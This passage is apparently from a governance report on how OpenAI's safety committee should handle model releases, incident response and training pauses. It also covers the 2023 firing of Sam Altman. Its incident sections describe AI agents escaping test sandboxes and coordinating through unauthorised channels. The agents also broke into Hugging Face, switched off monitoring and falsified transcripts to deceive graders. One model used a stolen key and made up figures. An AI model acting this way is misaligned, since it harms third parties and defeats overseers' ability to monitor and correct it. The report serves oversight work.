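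The case does show that OpenAI can abandon a planned launch while a rival goes ahead with its own. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that Anthropic released its Sonnet 5.5 model the same day. But caution was easier than usual that week. OpenAI had just paused training after its agents misbehaved, its president was due at the White House the next day, and Florida's attorney general was seeking an injunction to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks. A similar decision made without these pressures would be a better test.

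### Notice and evidence

A committee needs to hear about a launch before management sets the date if it is to have a real say in the decision. For a model that may reach a new capability threshold, 30 days' notice is a reasonable start. The notice needs to identify the exact version, the intended users, the tools the model can use and the closest threshold. A week may be enough for minor updates, provided the committee's staff can move an update to the 30-day timetable.

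If the deadline passes without a vote, the model should not be released. This rule gives management a reason to send complete evidence early, since any gap delays the launch. The rule needs one exception, for urgent changes that only add protection. For example, the chair alone could approve a repair to a broken filter and report it to the other members the same day.

Halfway through the notice period, management should deliver the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim should be specific enough to check, such as that this version of Astra, with these filters and this monitoring, will not enable an ordinary paying customer to break into well-defended systems. "Astra is safe" is too vague. The safety case should then list the smaller claims that the main claim depends on, with the evidence for each and the result that would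 prove it wrong.

The case can rest on three kinds of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop anyone from using it, or that the model would not misuse it on its own. OpenAI could not make the first argument about Astra's hacking, because it had already concluded that the model had the ability. The SSC could therefore have spent nearly all its time on the filters, the monitoring and the model's own conduct.

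Evidence of how models behave has become harder to get. OpenAI's Astra uses a new reasoning method, recurrent depth, which lets it work through a problem several times before acting. In TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security said the model hid its reasoning in most tested cases. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised not to scale further if the ability to monitor models' alignment fell "beyond a certain level". A committee should ask for that level as a number, along with Astra's score on the same measure.

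The file should also identify which company policy the model meets. At OpenAI, "complies with our framework" could refer to either the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework, which exists to satisfy legal requirements. According to Not For Private Gain, the Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to external releases and leaves out some of the Preparedness Framework's commitments. When OpenAI published the document, it said, in effect, that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation.

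Someone has to be responsible for the file and remain available to answer questions about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run OpenAI's Preparedness team for about five months, had moved to studying AI that improves itself. OpenAI disputed that it had broken up the work. Whichever account is right, the SSC needs to know who is responsible for the file.

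### Questions and dissent

Members should send their questions in writing so the answers become part of the file. They should then meet the testers without management and ask each one whether they would launch, delay or refuse, before any director gives an opinion. People who disagree with management's recommendation should be able to attach a page in their own words, because a manager summarizing their objection tends to turn "this test was invalid" into "some team members wanted further validation".

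The researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra evidently reached whoever made the decision. Three other safety researchers, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, raised theirs publicly in an open letter calling on the company to halt work on models that would be harder to monitor, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, a Greek report based on CNBC. OpenAI said it agreed with the principle of keeping its most advanced models open to monitoring. Since both sides accept that principle, the useful argument is about how much loss of monitoring is acceptable in a given model. Directors can have that argument before a launch if the dissent is in the file.

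### The choices between yes and no

Management usually asks for approval, and directors who have doubts may feel that their only alternative is a refusal. They have several others.

| Choice | When it suits | What the decision must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Approval with conditions | The risk depends on a safeguard that staff can check | The condition, who proves it is in place, and by when |
| Limited access | The danger depends on who uses the model | Who qualifies, what they may do, and how the company can withdraw access |
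| Staged release | Faults are likely to appear early and do limited damage | The length of each stage, the results that would end it, and who approves the next |
| Delay for a named test | One test could change the decision | The test, the result needed, and the deadline |
| Refusal | No available test or safeguard would reduce the risk enough | What must change before management can ask again |

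OpenAI combined limited access with a staged release for Astra. The stages seem to have been days apart, which is long enough to catch a filter that blocks ordinary work or a fault that appears constantly, but too short to learn much about patient attackers. A committee should also ask whether anyone has to approve the move to the second stage, because if it happens automatically on a set date, the first stage only delays the wider release.

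Governments may also want a model released in stages. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that officials made this request about GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. The SSC should learn of any such request at the same time as management, since officials may know of a threat that the company's tests did not cover.

All of these choices assume that the company can withdraw the model, as it can when customers use it through the company's servers. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a staged release is no protection and the committee should require much stronger evidence.

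A model that is refused public release still remains inside the company. OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying GPT-6.1 Astra model, which requires running it. When a model fails to stay within its authorisation, the committee that refuses its release should decide at the same meeting what staff may still use it for.

### A worked decision

Suppose staff think a model has a 2% chance of a serious failure over the next year. An unfinished test would catch 60% of such failures but needs four more weeks. If the test finds a fault, staff can fix it before the launch. Waiting therefore cuts the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 0.8%.

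Suppose also that the public gains $60 million from the model in every four-week period, compared with using existing models, and that a successor will replace it in a year. Launching now gives 13 periods of benefit, worth $780 million. Waiting gives 12, worth $720 million. All these numbers are invented. In millions of dollars, the expected value of each choice is:

*Launch now: 780 − 0.02 × harm*

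*Test first: 720 − 0.008 × harm*

Refusing altogether is worth zero.

| Harm from a serious failure | Launch now ($ million) | Test first ($ million) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 770 | 716 | Launch now |
| $5 billion | 680 | 680 | Equal |
| $50 billion | −220 | 320 | Test first |
| $1 trillion | −19,220 | −7,280 | Refuse |

The chance of failure is 2% in every row, so a committee told only that figure can't know whether to launch, test first or refuse. Testing first is better than launching once the harm exceeds $5 billion, and refusing is better than both above $90 billion.

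Limited access could justify release in the last case, but only if it greatly reduced the risk. If vetted users would receive a fifth of the benefit, or $144 million, the chance of a trillion-dollar failure would have to be below 0.0144%, which is less than a fiftieth of the 0.8% that remains after the test.

Suppose the harm would be $20 billion and the test would prevent $240 million of expected harm. Delaying the launch to run it would cost OpenAI Group $400 million in sales and withhold $60 million in benefits from the public. A director who counted both would put the cost of waiting at $460 million and vote to launch. Under clause 8 of the California memorandum, the lost sales don't count, so the director should weigh only the $60 million against the expected harm and vote to wait. The withheld benefits still count because the mission is to benefit humanity. An Anthropic director could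 lawfully weigh the lost sales too, and might vote to launch.

Restricting a model can withhold substantial benefits. OpenAI argued in August that models like Astra should help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. It later acknowledged that restricting the strongest functions would stop some agencies and businesses from doing this, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A committee that ignored these lost benefits would misread the mission as badly as one that took revenue into account.

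Management may argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for safety research. Clause 8 would mean very little if the board always accepted that argument. A director can ask which safety work the company would cancel because of a four-week delay and, if management can name any, count its loss against the delay.

The 2% chance of failure is the weakest part of the calculation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, so staff should give a range. If the chance of failure is between 0.5% and 5%, the harm at which testing becomes better than launching falls from $20 billion at the low end to $2 billion at the high end. If the possible harm is $50 billion, testing is better across the whole range, and the committee doesn't need to agree on an exact estimate. If it is $10 billion, the decision still depends on the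 estimate.

Averages also treat an irreversible catastrophe as just a very large loss. Directors may reasonably refuse a release at a lower level of expected harm when nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

### The written record and the review after launch

The committee should write down its decision before anyone announces the launch. One or two pages are enough to record the model version, the main evidence, the alternatives considered, the votes, the dissents and the reasons. If directors relied on benefits to the public, the record should include the estimate of those benefits. The approval should cover only the version that staff tested, and should lapse if they retrain it.

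After the launch, the committee should compare events with the safety case, perhaps after one week, 30 days and 90 days. Serious failures are too rare to show whether the estimates of their likelihood were accurate. If staff correctly estimate a 2% chance of serious failure for each of 20 launches, the expected number of failures is 0.4. The committee can check predictions about less serious problems much sooner. If the safety case predicted no more than two repeatable ways around a filter in the first month and outsiders found nine, the committee should trust the next prediction less and perhaps reopen the release decision.

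### How release decisions go wrong

The committee often comes in after management has already chosen the date. By then, salespeople have made promises and engineers have planned their next project, so a delay looks like a failure of planning. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reported. OpenAI did, however, drop its October date for GPT-6.1 Astra. Even so, a date is much easier to move if customers have never heard it. Management should describe any target date as subject to the committee's decision, including in internal plans.

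Approval by silence is hard to notice because nobody does anything wrong. For example, the chair might circulate a file on Thursday while two members are travelling, and the model launches because nobody has objected by Monday. The minutes would say "no concerns raised" even if nobody had read the file. A vote by name takes a few minutes and makes each member responsible for an answer.

A rival's launch creates a different kind of pressure. In December 2026, the Greek technology outlet InfoCom reported OpenAI's complaint that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training of its most capable models, without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful developers aren't at a disadvantage. Until such standards exist, directors should work out how the rival's launch changes both sides of the calculation. If the public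 can already use a similar model, a delay withholds less benefit. In the example above, a rival that supplied two-thirds of the benefit would cut the cost of waiting from $60 million to $20 million, and testing would become worthwhile at a harm of about $1.7 billion. But if attackers can also use the rival's model, launching adds less harm too. Losing customers to the rival is a business problem, which clause 8 excludes.

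Launch conditions fail when nobody checks them. If a committee approves a launch on five independent conditions, and each has a 90% chance of being in place at launch, the chance that all five are in place is about 59%. Anthropic's missing filters on contractors' chats went unnoticed for eleven months, so 90% isn't obviously pessimistic. Someone other than the person whose launch depends on a condition should prove that it is in place, and the launch system should stay locked until they do. Needing five conditions may also mean that the model isn't ready.

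### Secrecy or published reasons

Kolter had reasonable grounds for keeping the committee's proceedings confidential. Attackers could learn what to try from a detailed account of why directors worried about Astra. Staff may speak less freely if they expect to read their words in the press, and a rival could infer from a delay how far along OpenAI's next model is.

Total secrecy has serious drawbacks, however. For more than a year and a half, the public could not tell whether the SSC had ever delayed a model, and it found out only because Musk sued. Until then, outsiders could not have distinguished a committee that did its job from one that approved everything. Secrecy also protects management, which can overrule or ignore a committee without outsiders noticing. And officials who can't see a board's decisions may seek cruder controls, such as the injunction that Florida wants.

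Much of the useful information isn't sensitive. Kolter said in open court how many formal delays the committee had requested, with no obvious harm to OpenAI. After each major launch, the SSC could publish a short statement saying whether it had reviewed the model beforehand, which of the options it chose, how the vote split and whether it attached conditions. It could publish its technical reasons later, once staff have fixed the weaknesses those reasons describe. The US Federal Reserve similarly publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years.

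For models that never launch, the committee could report only a yearly count, which would reveal little to competitors. The California memorandum already requires OpenAI Group to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include in that report when and how the SSC used its power to halt or delay releases. The committee can send the full record to the attorneys general in confidence, so that someone outside OpenAI can check the published version against it.

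## Responding to incidents and stopping training

A committee that controlled only releases could not have prevented the most serious AI incident of 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of July's attack on Hugging Face to a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release and only a few of its staff used. The attacking agents were taking a security test at the time. In September, another OpenAI agent misbehaved during training. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

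Directors usually have weeks of warning before a launch but none before an incident. They therefore need to agree in advance who tells them, who keeps the evidence, who investigates, what stops, whom the company warns and what would justify a restart.

### From the attack to the lawsuit

During security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, coordinated through an unauthorised channel and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents.

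| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert points OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity by agents in a test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection, stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |
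| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 7 August | OpenAI finds that Astra may have critical hacking abilities and extends its stricter monitoring to it |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
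| 28 August | OpenAI starts the largest run |
| 20–25 September | An agent in training gets past an internet restriction, and OpenAI pauses most work on its most capable models |
| 23 October | OpenAI publishes a post that covers resuming frontier training |
| 16 November | California sues |

The July dates come mainly from OpenAI's report. OpenAI gave the 28 August restart date in *Path to Astra*, and the Press Trust of India reported the 20 September incident. The October post is OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

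There is no public record of what the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the OpenAI Foundation's board knew or decided on each of these dates. OpenAI wrote that its response teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" and that its usual safety governance processes covered the repairs. It described the SSC's general role but did not mention any briefing, meeting or vote. Sam Altman explained the August pause to the public, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, so he could have taken part in the second pause but not the August restart.

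Executives may have briefed the committee every day without OpenAI mentioning it. An SSC member can find out whether they did by asking when the chair first heard of the warnings in June and early July, when he heard of the connection with Hugging Face, and whether he heard of each pause and restart before or after management decided on it.

### What the reviews found

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. The most instructive chance came after a server crashed on 4 July and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, repaired the weaknesses they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents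 used it to reach the public internet.

OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or its significance. They repaired a server when they should have asked why supposedly isolated agents were working together. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

Luck also played a part in the eventual discovery. The attack on Hugging Face set off no alarm at OpenAI. The alert of 19 July came from agents' separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, and the two companies found that their evidence matched. Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, because it had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records.

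The outside review covered much less of this than its prominence suggests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates in scope, which excluded the May warnings. Its investigation process and planned repairs were also out of scope. The dates included the 27 June alert, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later.

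The public account of why OpenAI's staff did not stop the tests comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Those reasons are what matters most to a board, because continuing the tests was a management decision rather than a technical problem like the agents' behaviour.

### Notice and evidence on the first day

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure will set severity levels, and its triggers will include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also clarify who may pause work, notify affected companies and approve a restart. In the published description, OpenAI gives none of these decisions to directors. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, staff likewise notify "appropriate internal teams" of an incident.

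The SSC could ask for an additional requirement that notice of any incident at the top severity level go to its chair and a named deputy at the same time as the chief executive. An hour is a reasonable limit for sending it. The first notice will be incomplete and partly wrong, so it needs to identify only the model, the systems it reached, what is still running and who is in charge. Daily updates can follow. Since agents have been able to suppress alerts, the notice should go through a system that no agent can reach.

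The next task is to preserve evidence. This can conflict with stopping the harm, because responders want to delete rogue accounts and rebuild servers, which destroys traces. OpenAI kept a copy of the compromised server's storage on 5 July, and later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage instead of deleting them. A board should require the lab to preserve evidence in this way. It should also stop the automatic deletion of staff messages, because investigators can't reconstruct human decisions from server logs.

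AI incidents are harder to investigate because the AI systems involved may have edited the record. The agents tried to disguise what they had done because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record, and a director should ask whether they do. The Indian Express reported that in September OpenAI recommended storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them. Until a company does this, investigators should check transcripts against network records that the agents could not access.

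### An investigator who was not involved

The team that ran a test knows it best, but that team and the responders who let the test continue have the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. OpenAI sensibly brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. But CrowdStrike and the other outside experts were assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, so some of their work may be legally privileged. The privilege would normally belong to the company, and the Foundation might have to negotiate to see the results. A Foundation board that expects a serious dispute with management should hire its own lawyer and have the investigator report to that lawyer.

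METR has called for investigations into the causes of the agents' behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

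A board could require the basic facts within three days, an interim account within two weeks and a full report within 60 days. It should also ask what each manager knew and why the work continued, a question missing from METR's list. Answering it takes someone used to interviewing people, perhaps a former prosecutor or air-accident investigator, alongside the technical experts.

The investigator also needs to collect records directly. Wijk and colleagues planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the last time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI deserves credit for that, since a less cooperative company might have supplied only the first set. Sixty days is not generous for an investigation like this, because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and relied heavily on AI agents that they described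 as often unreliable.

### Deciding what stops

The staff who let the test continue after the 27 June alert may have been asking themselves whether the alert was probably serious. For most alerts the answer is no, so someone who always says no will usually be right.

A better rule is to compare the cost of stopping with the harm at stake. If stopping a test for a day costs $1 million and an undetected escape would do $200 million of damage, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape is above 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. The lab would break even with 199 false alarms for every real one. These figures are invented, but a lost day of testing nearly always costs much less than an attack on another company. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for pausing follows the same logic.

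More people should be able to stop work than to restart it. Directors are too slow to decide whether to halt a run, so any responder on duty should be able to do so without calling an executive. After a severe incident, only the safety committee should be able to approve the restart, which can wait for a meeting.

A lab can stop work on a model only partly without realising it. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models. On 29 July, staff found another saved version from the same family and shut that down too. The committee should ask someone outside the team that reported the shutdown to look for remaining copies of the suspect model and any models trained from it.

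OpenAI's later pauses differed greatly in scope. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff moved them to safer systems, Help Net Security reported. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, saying it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

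Anthropic also held back work after its own incidents, though more narrowly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it described halting cybersecurity evaluations run by outside parties and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The narrower pause may be just as strong a response, since Anthropic's known break-ins happened in misconfigured security tests. But because a company can call almost any interruption a "pause", directors of either company should ask for a list of what is still running, which would show the remaining risk.

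### Conditions for a restart

The restart of 7 July failed because staff relied on having fixed the known flaws and had no good evidence that the agents would not find others. OpenAI later learned that impossible tasks had driven much of the behaviour, so repairing the server did not remove the agents' reason for looking for a way out. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

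| Condition for restarting | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have dealt with the cause | They repaired the flaw the agents used | They also removed what led the agents to look for one |
| Containment holds | The system passed its usual checks | The company's strongest models tried to escape for a set time and failed |
| Monitoring works | It would have caught the last incident | It caught staged incidents that its builders had not seen |
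| Staff can stop the run | The company has a policy | Staff stopped a run in an unannounced drill at night |
| The first stop was complete | The team reports that it was | Someone else searched for remaining copies and found none |

The committee should write down the conditions for resuming work while it is still stopped and before anyone proposes a restart date. In August, ten days before the largest run started, OpenAI said it wanted to assess how models behaved in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". These are the right subjects, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much evidence it considered enough.

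Another agent escaped a restriction 23 days after the restart. This doesn't prove that the restart was a mistake, because the new monitoring caught the agent within minutes and the incident may have had nothing to do with the restarted run. But if the committee had set a condition such as "no agent reaches the internet for 60 days", the directors would have known at once that the company had to stop again. OpenAI did stop, but as far as the public record shows, it did so on management's judgement.

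### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy.

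The proposal still goes well beyond the Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold. Developers would document every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model can do, and describe how they avoid rewarding bad behaviour, contain and monitor the model, and investigate incidents. OpenAI also recommended a system that can alert someone on duty and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

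OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover internal deployment, so agents that staff use for their daily work would need a separate case. OpenAI has not published a safety case for a training run, so outsiders can't compare its practice with the guidelines.

The hardest problem is that a model keeps changing during training. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that produced the main research model and found that the model attempted to probe its surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the rate of the more serious kind rose sharply. A safety case approved on the first day would have been out of date before the run ended, and a director who saw only the overall rate would have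 missed the rise in serious cases.

Each safety case therefore needs limits beyond which it is no longer valid, with separate limits for serious behaviour. If a run exceeds one, it stops until someone approves a new case. This also answers the objection that engineers adjust training constantly and can't wait for directors, because the committee would approve the limits and engineers could make any changes within them.

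The committee should vote on the largest runs, on runs that use a substantially new training method, and on any restart after a severe incident. If that requires four 60-page safety cases a year, each member of a five-person committee would spend 12 hours a year reading them at three minutes a page. That is a tenth of the time each member would have at ten hours a month. Expert staff would have to check the evidence supporting the safety cases.

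OpenAI says it is writing a framework to codify these practices. The SSC could use that framework to replace the vague "may be" in OpenAI's account of the committee's role with a required vote on the largest training runs. Such a rule would also help settle whether the committee's powers extend to training.

OpenAI has since proposed similar checks for the whole industry. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a series of agreed thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open the threshold and what a developer must do to pass. In the meantime, the SSC can set OpenAI's own threshold.

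### Telling victims

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection between its models and the breach. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Earlier notice could have saved Hugging Face days of searching for a human attacker.

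The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, went much worse, with 84 days passing between the access and notice to Australia's government. That total includes the time taken to notice the access, to understand it and to tell the victim. It doesn't show whether monitoring missed the access for most of that period, or whether someone knew early and either chose to keep quiet or never decided what to do. The board should therefore have all three figures for every incident.

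Some delays happen after a lab has detected an incident. On 16 September, OpenAI published a new policy for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six incidents. It had discovered several of them on 25 May, 114 days earlier, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one incident, a model used someone's exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it had failed to find.

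Under the new policy, OpenAI plans to publish incidents even before it has finished investigating or fixing them. Researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. The committee should receive every report, including those the leaders set aside.

A company should warn a victim as soon as it has good reason to suspect that its agents gained access. The suspicion may turn out to be wrong, but an early warning lets the victim change passwords without waiting for confirmation. Management's lawyers may worry that early notice admits liability, but a short message can state the facts without addressing fault. Any delay beyond 24 hours should require written approval from the committee's chair.

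### Reports to authorities and the public

The law sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, but it is poorly suited to attacks like this one. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

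The EU's code of practice is stricter about hacking. Signatories should send a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if critical infrastructure suffered serious and irreversible disruption. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. If the code applied to the July attack, a report would have been due by about 25 July. It may not have applied, because its rules concern models on the European market and the main model involved was an unreleased research model. However, OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, and a version of it with fewer safeguards was also involved.

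OpenAI's framework for meeting these laws has a similar gap. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. Directors should not rely on the legal definition to decide what they tell governments. They can adopt a simpler rule that the company must report within five days any unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not a statute requires it.

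The attorneys general have a separate claim to information because they supervise the Foundation. The regular meetings in the California memorandum are too infrequent for emergencies, since even quarterly meetings could leave an incident unmentioned for three months. The SSC's chair could instead call both offices within a day of a severe incident. The call would be risky for the Foundation because either office may later investigate or sue it. Lawyers will want to approve the wording, which is reasonable if it takes hours and not weeks.

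A company should keep some details of an incident from the public, such as an unrepaired flaw, the name of a victim that prefers privacy or the identity of an employee who raised the alarm. OpenAI, for example, left one affected company unnamed in its report. The reasons for secrecy apply much less to regulators, who can receive secrets under legal protection, and hardly at all to the company's own directors. A public notice can still give the dates, the kind of system affected, the harm known so far and what the company has stopped.

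### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and take any profits from the conduct.

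California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state says it received little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

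These allegations are untested. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. Other labs have had similar incidents, and OpenAI has published more about its worst incident than the law clearly required, but neither fact rebuts the allegation that it withheld the rest.

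The state brings its claims under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not under charity law, and treats the Foundation and the Group together as "OpenAI". The court may therefore never directly decide whether the Foundation's directors did their job. But OpenAI could be forced to hand over the minutes and messages that would show what the directors knew. The complaint also quotes Christiano's warning about a catastrophic loss of control, though it attributes the words to "current and former employees". Directors who have publicly described a risk will find it hard to argue that they did not foresee it.

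The two defendants may also have different interests. The Group has good reason to contest every allegation, while the Foundation might serve its mission better by giving the state a full list of incidents and accepting some of the safeguards the state wants. If the same lawyers represent both, the Foundation's board may never hear about that option. Its directors should have separate legal advice, and Zico Kolter and Christiano, who have no seat on the Group's board, are the obvious people to ask for it.

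## Removing the chief executive

If management keeps withholding information about incidents or ignoring the safety committee, a board's last resort is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so on 17 November 2023, but they could not make the decision last. Five days later they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him were leaving the board.

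### The evidence and the vote

Ilya Sutskever testified that he spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. Departures earlier in 2023 had left six directors, so four votes were enough to remove Altman. The six were Altman, Sutskever, the chair Greg Brockman, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

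In October, two executives brought the board serious allegations and said they couldn't trust Altman, as Toner recalled in Zeff's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (2024). The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots, and he wrote them his 52-page memo. He also wrote one criticising Brockman. The New Yorker put the memos at about 70 pages in all, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026).

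Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal. In CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), she described a pattern involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley gave similar reasons, Piedmont Exedra reported, and added that senior leaders had raised concerns and that Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events".

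The majority was fragile because it needed the votes of both Toner and Sutskever. That October, a few weeks before the dismissal, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported her leaving the board.

### Five days in November

On **Thursday 16 November**, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that they would dismiss Altman and wanted her as interim chief executive. Most other executives did not know about the plan.

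The directors dismissed Altman on a video call around noon on Friday 17 November. They removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay as president. Their public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). It gave no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard only minutes before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening.

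In a later call, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call told The New Yorker that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their account in *OpenAI #16*, on his blog thezvi. Altman turned his house into what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

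On Saturday 18 November, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it could be consistent. She later said she had been responding to an OpenAI lawyer's "intimidation tactics", according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong that weekend.

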